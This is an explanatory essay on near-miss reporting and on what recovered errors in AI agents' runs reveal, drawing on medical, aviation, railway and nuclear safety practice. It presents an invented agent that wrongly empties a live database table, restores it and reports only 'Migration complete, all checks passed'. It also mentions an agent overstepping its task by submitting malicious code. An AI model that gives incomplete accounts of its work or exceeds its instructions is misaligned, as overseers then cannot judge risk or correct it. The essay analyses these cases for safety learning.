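# Near-miss reporting and what AI agents' recovered errors reveal

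## What is a near miss, and what counts as one in an AI agent's work?

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, either because someone or something stopped it or because of luck. Aviation, railways and hospitals collect reports of near misses to learn from them before anyone gets hurt. AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own have near misses too. The person who set the task usually reads only a short account at the end, which may well leave out mistakes the system made and fixed along the way.

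### Agents, trajectories and final reports

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line, a browser or a database. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, describes agents as calling tools, changing the state of the systems they work in, and adapting to the results. A coding agent, for instance, writes some code, runs the tests, reads the failures and tries again.

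The trajectory is the full record of a run, including the agent's messages, tool calls and their results. The final report is the short account the agent gives a person when it stops. Both are distinct from the state of the world. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends a run by saying it has booked a flight, but it has succeeded only if a reservation exists in the airline's database.

### An invented example

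In an invented example, a company asks an agent to move its customer records into a new database. The company's website reads and updates the records in a live table all day, so an engineer makes a copy for the agent to work on. Halfway through, the agent decides to empty the copy and refill it in a corrected format, and it issues a command to delete every row. The command goes to the live table because the connection setting, which determines which table the agent's tools act on, points there.

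The agent then counts the rows in the live table, expecting the usual number, and gets zero. It works out what it has done, finds the snapshot the company's systems saved last night, and restores the live table from it. For the rest of the job, it names the copy in each command but doesn't change the setting. It refills the copy from the restored table, loads the new database, confirms that the database matches the live table, and reports, "Migration complete, all checks passed."

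That report may be accurate, but a manager who reads it won't learn that the connection setting points to the live table, so the next person or agent to run a delete command could empty it again. She also won't learn that the recovery depended on a snapshot, and that a failed backup the night before would have left nothing to restore. Any records that customers created or changed between the snapshot and the deletion may also be gone. The agent's checks could not catch that loss because both sides of the comparison came from the same snapshot.

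### Error, harm and barrier

Medical researchers have done the most work to define these terms. *Towards an International Classification for Patient Safety* (Runciman, Hibbert and colleagues, 2009), which sets out the vocabulary for a World Health Organization (WHO) scheme, defines an error as a failure to carry out a plan as intended, or the use of a wrong plan. Errors are unintentional and include omissions; a deliberate departure from a rule is a violation. In the migration, the agent's plan to empty the copy was sound, but the agent carried it out wrongly. It also failed to check which table the setting named before it deleted anything, which was an omission.

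Runciman and colleagues define harm as injury, suffering, disability or death. Most agents today work on files and accounts, so for them harm must also include lost data, money in the wrong account, a service outage, or private information in the wrong hands.

A barrier is anything that can stop an error from causing harm, such as a test, a backup, a permission limit or a second person. The UK Airprox Board's *Contributory factors and risk ratings* refers to nine barriers against mid-air collision, which the Board considers when it assesses close calls between aircraft. One is that pilots see each other and turn away.

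The Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004) puts these elements in order using a model from the safety researcher Tjerk van der Schaaf. An initial failure creates a dangerous situation, in which the risk has risen but nothing bad has happened yet. The official barriers then fail to deal with it. Recovery then prevents harm, as an informal second line of defense in which somebody detects, understands and corrects the problem in time. The migration followed the same sequence. The delete command aimed at the wrong table was the initial failure, and the empty table behind a working website was the dangerous situation. No permission limit or confirmation step blocked the command. Recovery came from the agent, which happened to count the rows, and it was possible only because one official barrier, the nightly snapshot, was intact.

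The words "in time" matter here. Runciman and colleagues distinguish mitigation, which stops an incident from progressing towards harm, from amelioration, which makes up for harm afterwards. If the agent restored the table before any customer tried to log in, that was mitigation. If customers saw error messages for ten minutes first, the restore was amelioration, because some harm had already happened. The trajectory would contain the same commands in both cases.

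### Where the definitions part ways

People who use the term "near miss" have not settled on a definition. Woodier, Burnett and Sampson (2024), in *Updating Eindhoven*, consulted health professionals, regulators and representatives of other high-risk industries and found no clear agreement on the features of a near miss. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital*, asked nurses at a Chinese hospital to pick the right definition out of four. Only 33% did, while 42% chose the definition of a hazard.

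Runciman and colleagues call an incident a near miss only if it doesn't reach the patient. Suppose a nurse connects a unit of blood to the wrong patient's line. If someone notices before the blood flows, that is a near miss. If the blood flows and turns out to be compatible, they call it a no harm incident, and if the patient dies of the reaction, a harmful incident. The Institute of Medicine defines a near miss more broadly, as any act or omission that could have harmed the patient but did not "as a result of chance, prevention, or mitigation", which includes the compatible transfusion.

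These choices change how people classify real events. *Decision algorithm for when to use the ICD-11 3-part model*, a guide to coding hospital events, treats a patient's fall as a near miss if she gets up unhurt. Under the WHO definition, it is a no harm incident because the fall reached her. In *Patient Safety Definitions*, a briefing from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a nurse who spots a dispensing error while preparing a drug has found a near miss. If she hands the patient the wrong pill and the patient refuses it, that is an incident.

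The medical distinction is hard to apply to agents, because an agent's work has no obvious patient. If the live table is the patient, the deletion reached it, and the migration was at best a no harm incident. If the customers are the patient, the deletion may not have reached them. The wider definition avoids this problem and fits better here, but it groups errors that were caught in time with errors that were harmless by luck. WHO's scheme has a similar weakness. According to *Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care*, it does not distinguish events that carried no risk from events in which somebody intervened and prevented the harm. Some other schemes record separately whether anyone prevented the impact.

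Aviation starts from a judgement about closeness. For the UK Airprox Board, an "Airprox" is a situation in which, in the opinion of a pilot or controller, the distance between aircraft and their positions and speed were such that safety was or may have been compromised. An opinion is enough to open a case, and the Board then grades it. UK Airprox Board's *UKAB Findings on Contributory Factors and Risk* (2019) describes the grades:

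| Grade | What happened |
|---|---|
| A | Serious risk of collision; providence played a major part, and the pilots were unaware or could not act in time |
| B | Margins much reduced through chance, misjudgement or inaction, or a last-minute manoeuvre averted a likely collision |
| C | Safety degraded, but early action or fortunate circumstances meant no risk of collision |
| D | Too little information, or conflicting information, to judge |
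| E | Benign: normal safety standards applied |

Under the same guidelines, members judge what happened without speculating about what might have, and they rate the risk of a collision without considering how bad it would have been. Judging only what happened would be too lenient on the migration, because the snapshot existed and the table was restored. The Board also grades each barrier, so it can still identify heavy dependence on one of them. A reviewer who had only the message "Migration complete, all checks passed" would have to choose grade D.

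Researchers who study agents have given the term a narrower sense. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026), a paper from IBM Research, uses it for a run in which the agent skips a required check but the result is still correct. In the paper's example, a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a booking and says he made it that morning. Company policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. The agent cancels without looking up the booking date. If he was telling the truth, the database ends up as it should. The paper counts a tool call that changes data as a near miss if the policy required some piece of information and no earlier lookup in the run had obtained it.

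They also call this a latent failure, which is the safer name because railway safety staff might not call it a near miss. *Motivations for Incident Reporting*, a book chapter, describes a study of Scottish railways that distinguished near misses from unsafe acts. A driver whose wheels slipped and who overshot the platform by one and a half coach lengths had a near miss. Another driver, asked to test the rails with a controlled stop, committed an unsafe act by doing the test at reduced speed, so that it could not show how a train would brake in normal running. The unchecked cancellation is more like this unsafe act than the overshoot.

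A latent failure also differs from a recovered error, which is an error that someone or something noticed and repaired before the task ended. The migration included a recovered error, but the cancellation did not, because there was nothing to notice. A corrupt success is a run that scores as successful even though the agent broke the required procedure, and a false success is a run that failed even though the agent says it succeeded. Researchers have measured how often each occurs. If this morning's customer records are permanently lost, the migration was at least partly a false success, and the agent's final report would be the same.

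In October 2026, three US agencies also defined a "control near-miss" for AI agents that exceed their instructions, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

### What stopped the harm, and what the agent can know

For agents, sorting near misses by what prevented the harm is more useful than sorting them by how far the error got, because it shows who can report them. For example, who can report a mistaken delete command depends on what kept it from causing harm.

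If the agent notices the problem, as in the original story, it has the evidence, because both the zero and the restore are in its trajectory. It may still understand only part of what went wrong. It could see an empty table and restore it without tracing the fault to the connection setting.

Now suppose a barrier prevents the harm. The agent's database account lacks permission to delete rows in the live table, so the database blocks the deletion and returns an error message that the agent can read. Other barriers work without alerting the agent. The Institute of Medicine lists standby equipment that takes over automatically among a hospital's official defences, and a website can similarly switch to a standby database when the main table goes empty.

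Another person may step in. Health PEI's *What is a Harmful/No Harm Incident?* (2025), guidance for care staff, describes a newer employee who is about to seat two residents in the same dining area, though they do not get along, when a colleague interjects. The employee learns of her mistake on the spot. An agent learns of its mistake only if the person acts during the run, say by refusing to approve a command, and even then it may not learn why. If an engineer finds the empty database table an hour after the final report and restores it herself, the agent has already reported that all went well. People outside the organisation can also intervene. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes British tests this July in which a volunteer project's maintainer refused malicious code from an agent, though that agent was overstepping its task rather than making an honest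 mistake.

Or only luck prevented the harm, because the website had stopped using that table last week and nobody needed the rows. The agent then has nothing to report, because nothing appeared to go wrong during the run. Pilots can be in the same position, and grade A of the British scheme explicitly includes crews who never saw the other aircraft.

So even a fully candid agent could report only the errors it noticed and the refusals that reached it. A trace checker is a program or model that searches the trajectory for errors independently of what the agent reports. It can find a skipped lookup that the agent missed, because the record shows no lookup, but it cannot tell from the trajectory alone that the table was out of use.

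Real cases often mix these. In the migration, the agent noticed the error and the snapshot worked, but the amount lost was a matter of luck, because it depended on how many customers had been busy that morning.

### Ordinary trial and error

Agents make many mistakes that don't need reporting, such as mistyping a command, opening the wrong file, or writing code that fails its tests several times before it passes. Counting all of these as near misses would make the few that matter hard to find. Hospitals have the same problem. In *Fix and forget or fix and report* (Hewitt and Chreim, 2015), a study of 40 practitioners at an Ontario hospital, a nurse described picking up the wrong bag of intravenous fluid during a busy shift, realising it and putting it back. She had been told to file a report each time, but said "we would drown in paperwork if we did that".

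A workable test is whether the action, when the agent took it, could have damaged something people rely on if nothing had intervened. The deletion passes this test, but a mistyped command that the computer does not recognise fails it, as does a broken function in the agent's own scratch folder. Another nurse in the same study reasoned similarly about a prescription that was a hundred times too high. She thought she should report it because it could have been harmful, even though the patient never got the dose.

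Rabinovich and colleagues separate tools that change data from tools that only read it, which is a useful but rough first filter that errs in both directions. Emptying the copy would have changed data but been ordinary work, while an agent that only reads a file of passwords can do damage if it then pastes them into a public message. The same delete command is routine against one table and dangerous against another, so a reviewer has to know which table the command targeted.

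Whether a failing test counts as a near miss depends on when it fails. While the agent is still writing a program, failing tests are a normal part of the work. If the agent has declared the program finished and a test at the point of release catches a fault that would have charged customers twice, the failure is a near miss, because a barrier stopped an error before it caused harm.

Some problems are worth recording even though they don't count as near misses. Hewitt and Chreim heard of nurses who tore open five or six dried-out alcohol swabs to find a wet one and carried on, until somebody asked why all the swabs were dry. No single dry swab was a near miss, and the same is true of each error when an agent tries the same wrong file path in every run. Runciman and colleagues also use the term "reportable circumstance" for danger without any incident. Their example is a team that takes a defibrillator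 to an emergency and discovers that it does not work, although in the end nobody needed it. An agent that finds it has permission to delete the live table, but never does so, has found a similar danger.

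## What does a recovered error reveal that a clean success does not?

A run fails when the agent makes a dangerous error and nothing stops that error in time. The failure rate is therefore the product of two numbers:

failure rate = error rate × escape share

The error rate is the chance that a run contains a dangerous error. The escape share is the fraction of those errors that get past every barrier, including the agent's own checks. An agent that errs in one run in ten, behind barriers that miss one error in fifty, fails about once in 500 runs. So does an agent that errs in one run in a hundred, behind barriers that miss one error in five. Their success records look the same, and only their caught errors distinguish them.

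### Two agents with perfect records

Suppose agents A and B each finish 200 runs without a failure. A reviewer reads all 400 trajectories and finds 2 recovered errors in A's runs and 60 in B's, at most one per run. Assume for now that she missed none.

The perfect records alone set an upper limit on both agents' failure rates. An agent that failed in 1.5% of its runs would have only about a 5% chance of completing 200 without a failure. More generally, by the rule of three, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended using the rule for series of more than 30 patients. They were addressing surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths from their keyhole operations. For both A and B, 3/200 gives 1.5%. Either agent would need 3,000 runs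 without a failure to lower the limit to 0.1%.

A best guess takes more than a ceiling. One common method starts from a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before any data come in. After k events in n trials, the average estimate is then (k + 1)/(n + 2), as if someone had added one imaginary trial with the event and one without it. Applied to the error rate and the escape share in turn, it gives these figures:

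| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered errors in 200 runs | 2 | 60 |
| Failures | 0 | 0 |
| Ceiling on the failure rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Estimated error rate | 3/202 = 1.5% | 61/202 = 30% |
| Estimated escape share | 1/4 = 25% | 1/62 = 1.6% |
| Estimated failure rate | 0.37% | 0.49% |

B made thirty times as many errors as A, but its estimated failure rate is only about a third higher. Even that gap means little, because A's escape share of 25% comes almost entirely from the prior. The uniform prior has a mean of 50%, and two recoveries are too few to move the estimate far from it. If half of A's errors normally escaped, there would still be a one in four chance that both would be recovered. B's escape share of 1.6% is based on 60 observations, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 5%.

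In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn that priors statisticians regard as neutral can give very different answers when an event has never happened, as here. Under one of these, the Jeffreys prior, the estimated failure rate is 0.21% for A and 0.25% for B. They advise people to use a prior that reflects what they already know. Their example is a new contrast agent for X-rays that had caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three allows a risk of up to 1.8%, but doctors knew that the old agent harmed 0.15% of patients. With a prior built around that figure, the 95% limit for the new agent drops to 0.11%.

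Multiplying the upper limit for the error rate by the upper limit for the escape share is too cautious. It gives about 2.4% for A and 1.8% for B, both above the 1.5% that the same 200 runs support directly. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes the general point that combining such limits gives a more pessimistic result than the 5% level used for each.

So as long as the work, its setting and its barriers stay the same, knowing about the recovered errors barely helps a manager predict which of the two agents is more likely to fail on its next run.

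### The same agents behind weaker barriers

If both agents moved to a company with looser permissions and no nightly backup, where one dangerous error in ten causes a failure, A would fail in 0.15% of its runs and B in 3.0%. Over a thousand runs, A would fail once or twice and B about thirty times.

The recovered errors were a sign of how much B depended on its barriers. In the old setting, those barriers must have stopped well over nine in ten errors, since barriers that stopped only nine in ten would have had a 0.2% chance of stopping all 60. Somebody who saw only two lists of 200 successes would have had no reason to treat the agents differently before the move. This matters because people who run agents often change the setting, for instance by granting wider permissions or dropping a human approval step after a few quiet months.

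The recovered errors also become informative if the escape share is already known from elsewhere. Suppose a company runs thousands of agents behind the same barriers and has found that 1% of dangerous errors escape. Each agent's failure rate is then 1% of its error rate, or 0.015% for A and 0.30% for B, so a count of recovered errors predicts failures long before either agent has failed. Risk analysts borrow from related data in a similar way when accidents are too rare to count. *Precursor-based hierarchical Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation* (2013), which uses the Deepwater Horizon disaster as its case, reports that data on lesser events help make such estimates more accurate.

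The borrowed 1% becomes less reliable for B the more B's errors differ from the fleet's. If B mostly mistypes table names and the fleet mostly makes wrong payments, the 1% may be far off for B. Researchers have tested in several industries whether counts of minor events track serious ones.

### What an account adds to a count

A count of 60 recoveries doesn't show how each error was stopped. Suppose a permission limit blocked 50 of B's errors, automated tests caught 9 of the remaining 10, and a human reviewer caught the last. The permission limit missed one error in six and the tests missed one in ten. The reviewer has faced only one error, which is too few to show how reliable she is.

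With those details, an engineer can estimate what a change would do. If she removed the permission limit, for example, the share of errors that escape should rise about sixfold, provided the tests catch the errors it used to block as reliably as they catch others. She can also see that the one error that reached the human reviewer deserves more attention than the 50 stopped at the first barrier, because the reviewer was the last barrier. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* says one reason to collect reports is that they help people find out why accidents don't happen and strengthen the safeguards that have already worked.

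The account may also show where the errors began. If 40 of the 60 came from one misleading setting, like the connection setting in the migration, correcting that setting would cut B's error rate from 30% to about 10% without any improvement to the barriers.

Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, recommends that safety programmes rank events separately by frequency and by risk. The frequency ranking points to weaknesses in the facilities, and the risk ranking points to the kinds of event with less protection against them. The first corresponds closely to the error rate and the second to the escape share. An event near the top of either ranking calls for a repair, but the kind of repair usually differs between the two.

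### How nuclear regulators weigh a near miss

Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, points out that when accidents are rare, organisations have few to learn from. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore studies precursors, events that complete part of the path to an accident. It set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident damaged a reactor core.

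The programme had data from the start, because the law already required plants to report failures of safety functions. Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute", since the NRC keeps inspectors at every plant and the penalties are severe. Reviewers discard about 85% of the reports at a first screening, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). For the rest, analysts calculate how likely the event was to end in core damage.

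The analysts start from a computer model of the plant that lists the sequences of failures that could lead to core damage and gives each failure a probability. If something happened that could have started an accident, such as a loss of outside power, they enter it as a certainty. They mark any equipment that broke as failed and leave the rest at its ordinary chance of failing. The model then gives the conditional core damage probability. As an invented example, suppose a plant without outside power depends on two emergency generators, each of which fails one time in fifty. If their failures are unrelated, both fail one time in 2,500. If one was already broken, the chance of having neither is one in fifty. The analysts leave anything the crew might do to recover out of the first estimate and consider it afterwards.

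When a safety system was out of order but no accident began, the analysts calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage over the whole period it lasted. In one of the NRC's examples, a generator was later found to have been unusable for 15 days, and for 7 of those days the other generator was down for maintenance. The analysts calculate the increase separately for the 8 days with one generator and the 7 days with none, then add the results. An agent that had been able to delete a live table for three months, but never did, would need the same kind of calculation.

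An event generally counts as a precursor if its probability is at least one in a million. The NRC calls it important at one in ten thousand and significant at one in a thousand, and significant events go into reports to Congress. At some plants, the minimum is higher for events that could have started an accident, so that routine shutdowns in which all the safety equipment worked don't count as precursors.

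The conditional probability plays the part of the escape share, except that analysts calculate it from a model instead of waiting for enough errors to count. This is the reverse of the UK Airprox Board's practice of judging only what happened, and it can give a high score to an event that hurt nobody. The worst event on the NRC's list is a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which an engineer started while using a candle to look for air leaks. Its score is 0.4. (The list excludes Three Mile Island, where the core was actually damaged.)

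Counting precursors is not enough to track risk, because in the programme's early results they became more frequent while the estimated risk fell. Sattison reports 169 precursors for 1969 to 1979, with an estimated 2.3 cases of severe core damage per thousand reactor-years. For 1980 and 1981 there were 58, a higher yearly rate, but the estimate fell to 0.16 per thousand reactor-years. The analysts attributed the lower risk to more reliable systems, added protection and precursors in which failures were less closely linked. The reports on these two periods used the same selection criteria, but later reports changed both the criteria and the models, and Sattison advises against reading overall trends from the series.

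### Davis-Besse

The most recent event on the list to reach one in a thousand came to light in March 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) reports that water containing boric acid had leaked through cracks in a nozzle on top of the reactor vessel and eaten a cavity through the carbon steel of the vessel's head. Only a stainless steel lining about 9.5 mm thick was left there to hold back the reactor's coolant at full pressure. The lining was designed to resist corrosion, not to hold the vessel together.

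Workers found the cavity by accident. They were repairing the nozzle when it tipped over and came to rest against its neighbour, which could not have happened if the steel around it had been sound. There had been earlier signs. Boric acid had clogged filters, settled on the fins of air coolers and built up on the head, where photographs from 2000 show it plainly. In 1993 the industry had concluded, and the NRC had agreed, that somebody would notice such a leak before it did serious damage. In 2001 the NRC asked plants to inspect their nozzles, but it granted Davis-Besse's request to wait until early 2002.

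No accident had begun, so the analysts calculated the added risk over the period of the fault. They arrived at six in a thousand, 6,000 times the threshold for a precursor. That figure included the corrosion and two other faults that the plant had discovered on different dates. Debris might have clogged the emergency sump, and the high-pressure injection pumps might have failed when drawing from it. The plant would have needed both the sump and the pumps if the lining had burst. Anyone who judged the plant by its results up to that point would have seen a reactor that ran without an accident.

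### Does recovery show competence?

One could object that B's record is a good sign. B got into trouble 60 times without a bad outcome, which looks like evidence that B, or the system around it, handles trouble well.

If two agents each make 60 dangerous errors, and one recovers from all of them while the other recovers from 50, the first is clearly better. B's 60 recoveries also provide evidence about its escape share that we don't have for A. But we have that evidence only because B erred so often. In the old setting, B's skill at recovery roughly offsets its higher error rate, so that skill is no reason to prefer B to A.

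It also matters whether the agent or its environment caught the errors. If B caught most of its errors by counting the rows after every delete command, it will take that habit to the next company. If the database's permission limit caught them, B won't take that protection with it. The estimate that B would fail in 3% of its runs behind weaker barriers assumes that one error in ten escapes there. That rate may be too high for an agent that catches nearly all its own errors.

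The NRC has a strict standard for giving credit for recoveries. A plant may ask the analysts to consider a backup system that could have helped it recover. According to the NRC, they will do so only if a procedure for using the system existed at the time, the operators had already trained on it, and there would have been enough time to carry it out. The plant must also show that using the system would not have interfered with other recovery efforts.

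Workers at Browns Ferry kept the reactor safe with improvised repairs, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* calls the outcome "far from guaranteed". The warehouse was not required to stock the spare parts, the alternative pumps and power supplies had not been tested as thoroughly as safety equipment is, and the workers had little time.

An error can be serious even when people recover from it quickly and skilfully. In 1994, operators at the Wolf Creek nuclear plant in Kansas carried out two operations at the same time, which was not permitted, and 9,200 gallons of reactor coolant drained into a storage tank. They diagnosed the problem immediately and closed a valve. The NRC still put the chance of core damage from the event at three in a thousand, half the figure for Davis-Besse.

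By the same standard, an agent's recovery would count as competence if the agent found the error through a check it always makes and fixed it, with time to spare, by a method that will be available next time. An agent that happened to look at the right table and find a recent backup has shown much less competence.

### When errors and barriers share a cause

The formula is arithmetically correct whatever causes the failures. But people can misjudge the escape share if they estimate it from the errors that were caught, or by multiplying together the chances that each barrier fails. Suppose three barriers each miss one error in ten. If their failures are unrelated, all three miss the same error one time in a thousand. But suppose one error in a hundred has a cause that also disables all three barriers. The escape share is then about 1.1%, eleven times as high, and B would have a better than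 even chance of making 60 errors, none of which had that cause.

Reactors have had many such cases, several of them on the NRC's list. At the Robinson plant in 1971, both emergency generators failed in testing after somebody moved their oil pressure switches to a wall about 15 feet away, where trapped air and cold, thick oil caused low readings. At Kewaunee in 1975, resin beads leaked into a water tank and clogged the strainers of all the emergency feedwater pumps, even though the pumps ran on different kinds of power. At Salem in 1983, both breakers that should have automatically shut down the reactor stuck in the same way. A manual shutdown followed about three seconds later, and both breakers stuck again three days after that.

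A shared cause can also leave errors uncounted. The example assumed that the reviewer of A and B found every dangerous error, but a real reviewer finds only those that left a trace she can recognise. If she relies on what the agents report, B's 60 may be partly due to B reporting more. Tamuz similarly argues that changes in the number of reports in a voluntary reporting scheme for American pilots are not a reliable guide to changes in safety.

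For agents, the most worrying shared cause is probably a misunderstanding. An agent might misread a request to refund customers who were charged twice as covering everyone who bought two items. It then writes both the refund program and the tests from that misreading, and the tests pass. A second copy of the same model reviewing the work may well misread the request in the same way. If it does, the money goes to the wrong people and the trajectory contains no recovered error.

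## Do recovered errors predict serious failures?

An error that an agent recovers from may be an early sign of a serious failure, or it may be a kind of slip that never does much damage. The probability model in the previous section cannot distinguish these cases, because it assumes that the errors barriers catch are of the same kind as the errors that escape. Safety researchers have argued over that assumption since the 1930s, and some have tested it with data from railways, mines and computer memory.

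### Heinrich's triangle

*The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (Wright, 2002) describes an estimate from H. W. Heinrich's 1931 book, *Industrial Accident Prevention*. Heinrich estimated that of every 330 accidents of the same kind involving the same person, such as a worker slipping on the same oily step, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a disabling injury. Safety managers usually draw the three numbers as a triangle, with the disabling injury at the top.

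Heinrich thought employers were wrong to concentrate on major injuries. He sorted about 50,000 accidents by cause, such as faulty instruction, inattention and poor discipline, and reported that harmless accidents and major injuries had the same main causes. If so, a factory that fixed the causes of its many harmless accidents would also prevent the rare serious ones.

Frank Bird, who worked for another insurer, later repeated the count with 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies. For each serious injury he found 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents that damaged property and 600 incidents with no visible damage. Like Heinrich, he concluded that companies should focus on the bottom of the triangle.

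### What the critics found

In *Reviewing Heinrich*, Manuele (2011) describes unsuccessful attempts to find the research behind the triangle. Dan Petersen, who co-wrote the book's fifth edition, told him that he and his co-author had only the earlier editions to work from. So nobody can check how Heinrich collected his information or how good it was. According to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, Manuele had also complained that Heinrich changed the ratio in later editions without saying why. It is also hard to see how Heinrich could have counted 300 accidents that hurt nobody, since an insurer hears about accidents when somebody makes a claim.

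The data on causes also have problems. Wright notes that Heinrich gave each accident a single cause, seems to have assigned all the causes himself, and reported no check on whether another person would have chosen the same ones. The chart comparing the causes appeared only in the first edition.

Other ratios differ from Heinrich's and from each other. West German records gave an estimated 70,000 near accidents for each fatal one. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* reports that 119 employees died and 33,738 were injured on American railroads between 1997 and 2000, or about 284 injuries per death. Among contractors there were 31 deaths and 1,466 injuries, about 47 per death. Contractors may have been doing more dangerous work, or they may have been less willing to report minor injuries, and the ratio doesn't show which. Similarly, an agent with few recorded recovered errors per failure may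 make mostly dangerous errors, or it may not report the small ones.

The inference is even weaker than the data. A correct ratio of harmless to serious accidents would still only describe past accidents. To predict anything, it would have to stay the same when the workplace changed. Suppose a factory has 300 harmless accidents in a year, 290 from trips on a staircase and 10 from a metal press, and one serious injury, also from the press. A handrail that prevented every trip would cut harmless accidents by 97% but leave the press as dangerous as before.

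Tinline and a colleague, whose 1993 work Wright reviews, found little or no correlation between accidental chemical releases and injuries that led to lost working time. At one Dutch chemical plant, the safety researcher Andrew Hale found that nearly all such injuries happened away from the chemical process, while people were walking around the site or using the stairs. A manager there would have learned nothing about the risk of an explosion from a fall in injuries.

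The link is sometimes stronger when the smaller events are more similar to the serious ones. Groeneweg, another researcher Wright cites, reports figures from oil companies that show a correlation of 0.66 between deaths and injuries that made workers miss work, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation was 0.47 for milder injuries, after which the worker did a different job the next day. But some companies had not recorded the milder injuries at all, and the companies defined both categories differently, so differences in record-keeping may explain part of the gap.

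The fifth edition of Heinrich's own book, published in 1980, rejected the idea that minor and severe injuries have the same causes. It reported that handling materials accounted for 25% of temporary disabilities but only 6% of deaths and permanent total disabilities. Electricity accounted for 13% of the most severe injuries and almost none of the less severe ones. The book also cited national figures in which the frequency of injuries had fallen by 80% over 40 years, while the rate of deaths and permanent total disabilities had fallen by 67%. Petersen took the gap as evidence against a common cause. Wright thinks the same figures suggest that frequency and severity are related, since both fell substantially. The figures can't settle the question, because safer machines or a shift to office work could have lowered both rates without either one causing the other to fall.

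### Do near misses and accidents have the same causes?

Wright argues that much of this dispute comes from confusing how often accidents of each severity happen with why they happen. A car and a train may collide at a level crossing because the driver tried to beat the train or because the warning lights failed. How many people die depends on other things, such as the train's speed and the number of passengers. The same failed lights could cause a near miss one day and a disaster the next, with no fixed ratio of near misses to disasters.

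The surviving part of Heinrich's theory is the common cause hypothesis, the idea that near misses and accidents arise from the same causes in similar proportions. If it is true, an organisation can learn what to repair from near misses, even though it can't predict how many people will die by counting them.

Hale prefers a narrower version, in which only near misses that could have become serious share their causes with serious accidents. This is sensible but hard to apply. Train drivers who reported to a confidential scheme in Britain judged that a third of the incidents could have killed somebody. The scheme's administrators also tried rating the reports, but their ratings were unreliable. The narrower version also risks excluding useful cases. When a driver passes a red signal, the track layout at that spot determines whether a collision was possible, but the reason he missed the signal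 may be the same everywhere. Likewise, a delete command run on a disused table may come from the same wrong setting as one run on a live table.

To test the hypothesis, Wright collected 240 incidents from one British railway company. Of these, 17 had killed or injured someone, 25 had caused damage and 198 were near misses. She read each report, drew a tree of the events, and assigned causes from a list of 21, including inattention, fatigue, poor maintenance and inadequate training. She assigned 750 causes in all, then compared their proportions across the three kinds of incident. If inattention made up a fifth of the causes of near misses, say, it should also make up about a fifth of the causes of injuries.

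Only three of the 21 causes differed significantly. Poor procedures, inadequate training and "knowledge-based errors", in which a person reasons wrongly about an unfamiliar situation, each made up a larger share of the causes of deaths and injuries than of near misses. Wright calls this qualified support for the hypothesis.

The qualification is needed partly because the company investigated some incidents more thoroughly than others. Every death or injury went through a formal inquiry with witnesses and expert evidence. Most of the near-miss data came from a manager's interview with the driver or from one person's confidential account. Drivers tended to say little in the interviews because they could lose their driving duties after three passed signals. The inquiries found more causes, an average of 4.6 for each injury compared with 2.9 for each near miss, so Wright compared proportions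 instead of totals. But an inquiry is also better able to find faults in training and procedures than a driver describing his own mistake, so the three differences may partly reflect how thoroughly the incidents were investigated.

The sample may also have been too small to show real differences. The 17 most serious incidents had only 78 causes between them, on average fewer than four for each item on the list. Wright sorted the causes into four broad groups and found no significant differences, but she used a strict threshold because she was making several comparisons. Two groups, technical faults and a group covering training, maintenance and communication with managers, would have differed at the usual 5% level. The test found no large mismatch between near misses and accidents, but smaller ones could easily exist.

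*Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) repeated the comparison with Dutch trains that had passed signals at danger and found the same pattern of causes in accidents and near misses. That is encouraging for this kind of incident, where the error is nearly identical each time and the outcome depends heavily on what else is on the track.

Near misses resemble unsafe acts much less. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* describes Wright's analysis of an earlier set of Scottish reports, in which technical faults made up 21% of the causes of near misses but only 1% of the causes of unsafe acts. Remote causes, those that lay with management and the organisation, made up 30% and 54% respectively. This is a reason not to combine an agent's latent failures and recovered errors into one measure. An agent may skip a required check because its instructions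 are unclear and mistype a table name because two names look alike, and fixing the cause of one error would not prevent the other.

### Deaths at the same mine

A direct way to test prediction is to follow many workplaces over time and see whether those with more small accidents later have more deaths. Yorio and Moore (2018) did this for American mines in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*. The study covered 27,446 establishments between 2000 and 2012, most of them sand and gravel mines, according to *The safety triangle*, an ISHN interview about the research. They used government records to calculate how the probability of a death depended on the number of earlier near misses and lesser injuries. They concluded that, under certain conditions, less severe events at a mine can help predict a later death there.

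This is better evidence than a triangle, because the small events come first and the comparison is between real sites. But a mine with a thousand workers will have more sprains and more deaths than a mine with ten, so researchers have to adjust for hours worked. The same goes for agents, since an agent that does ten times as much work will probably have more recoveries and more failures even if each hour of its work is equally safe.

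### Corrected errors in computer memory

The closest parallel to a recovered error comes from computer hardware. Servers store extra bits with their data so that the memory system can detect a flipped bit and restore the right value. This is called a correctable error, and it is usually invisible to software. If too many bits flip at once, the system cannot repair them, and the resulting uncorrectable error typically crashes the machine.

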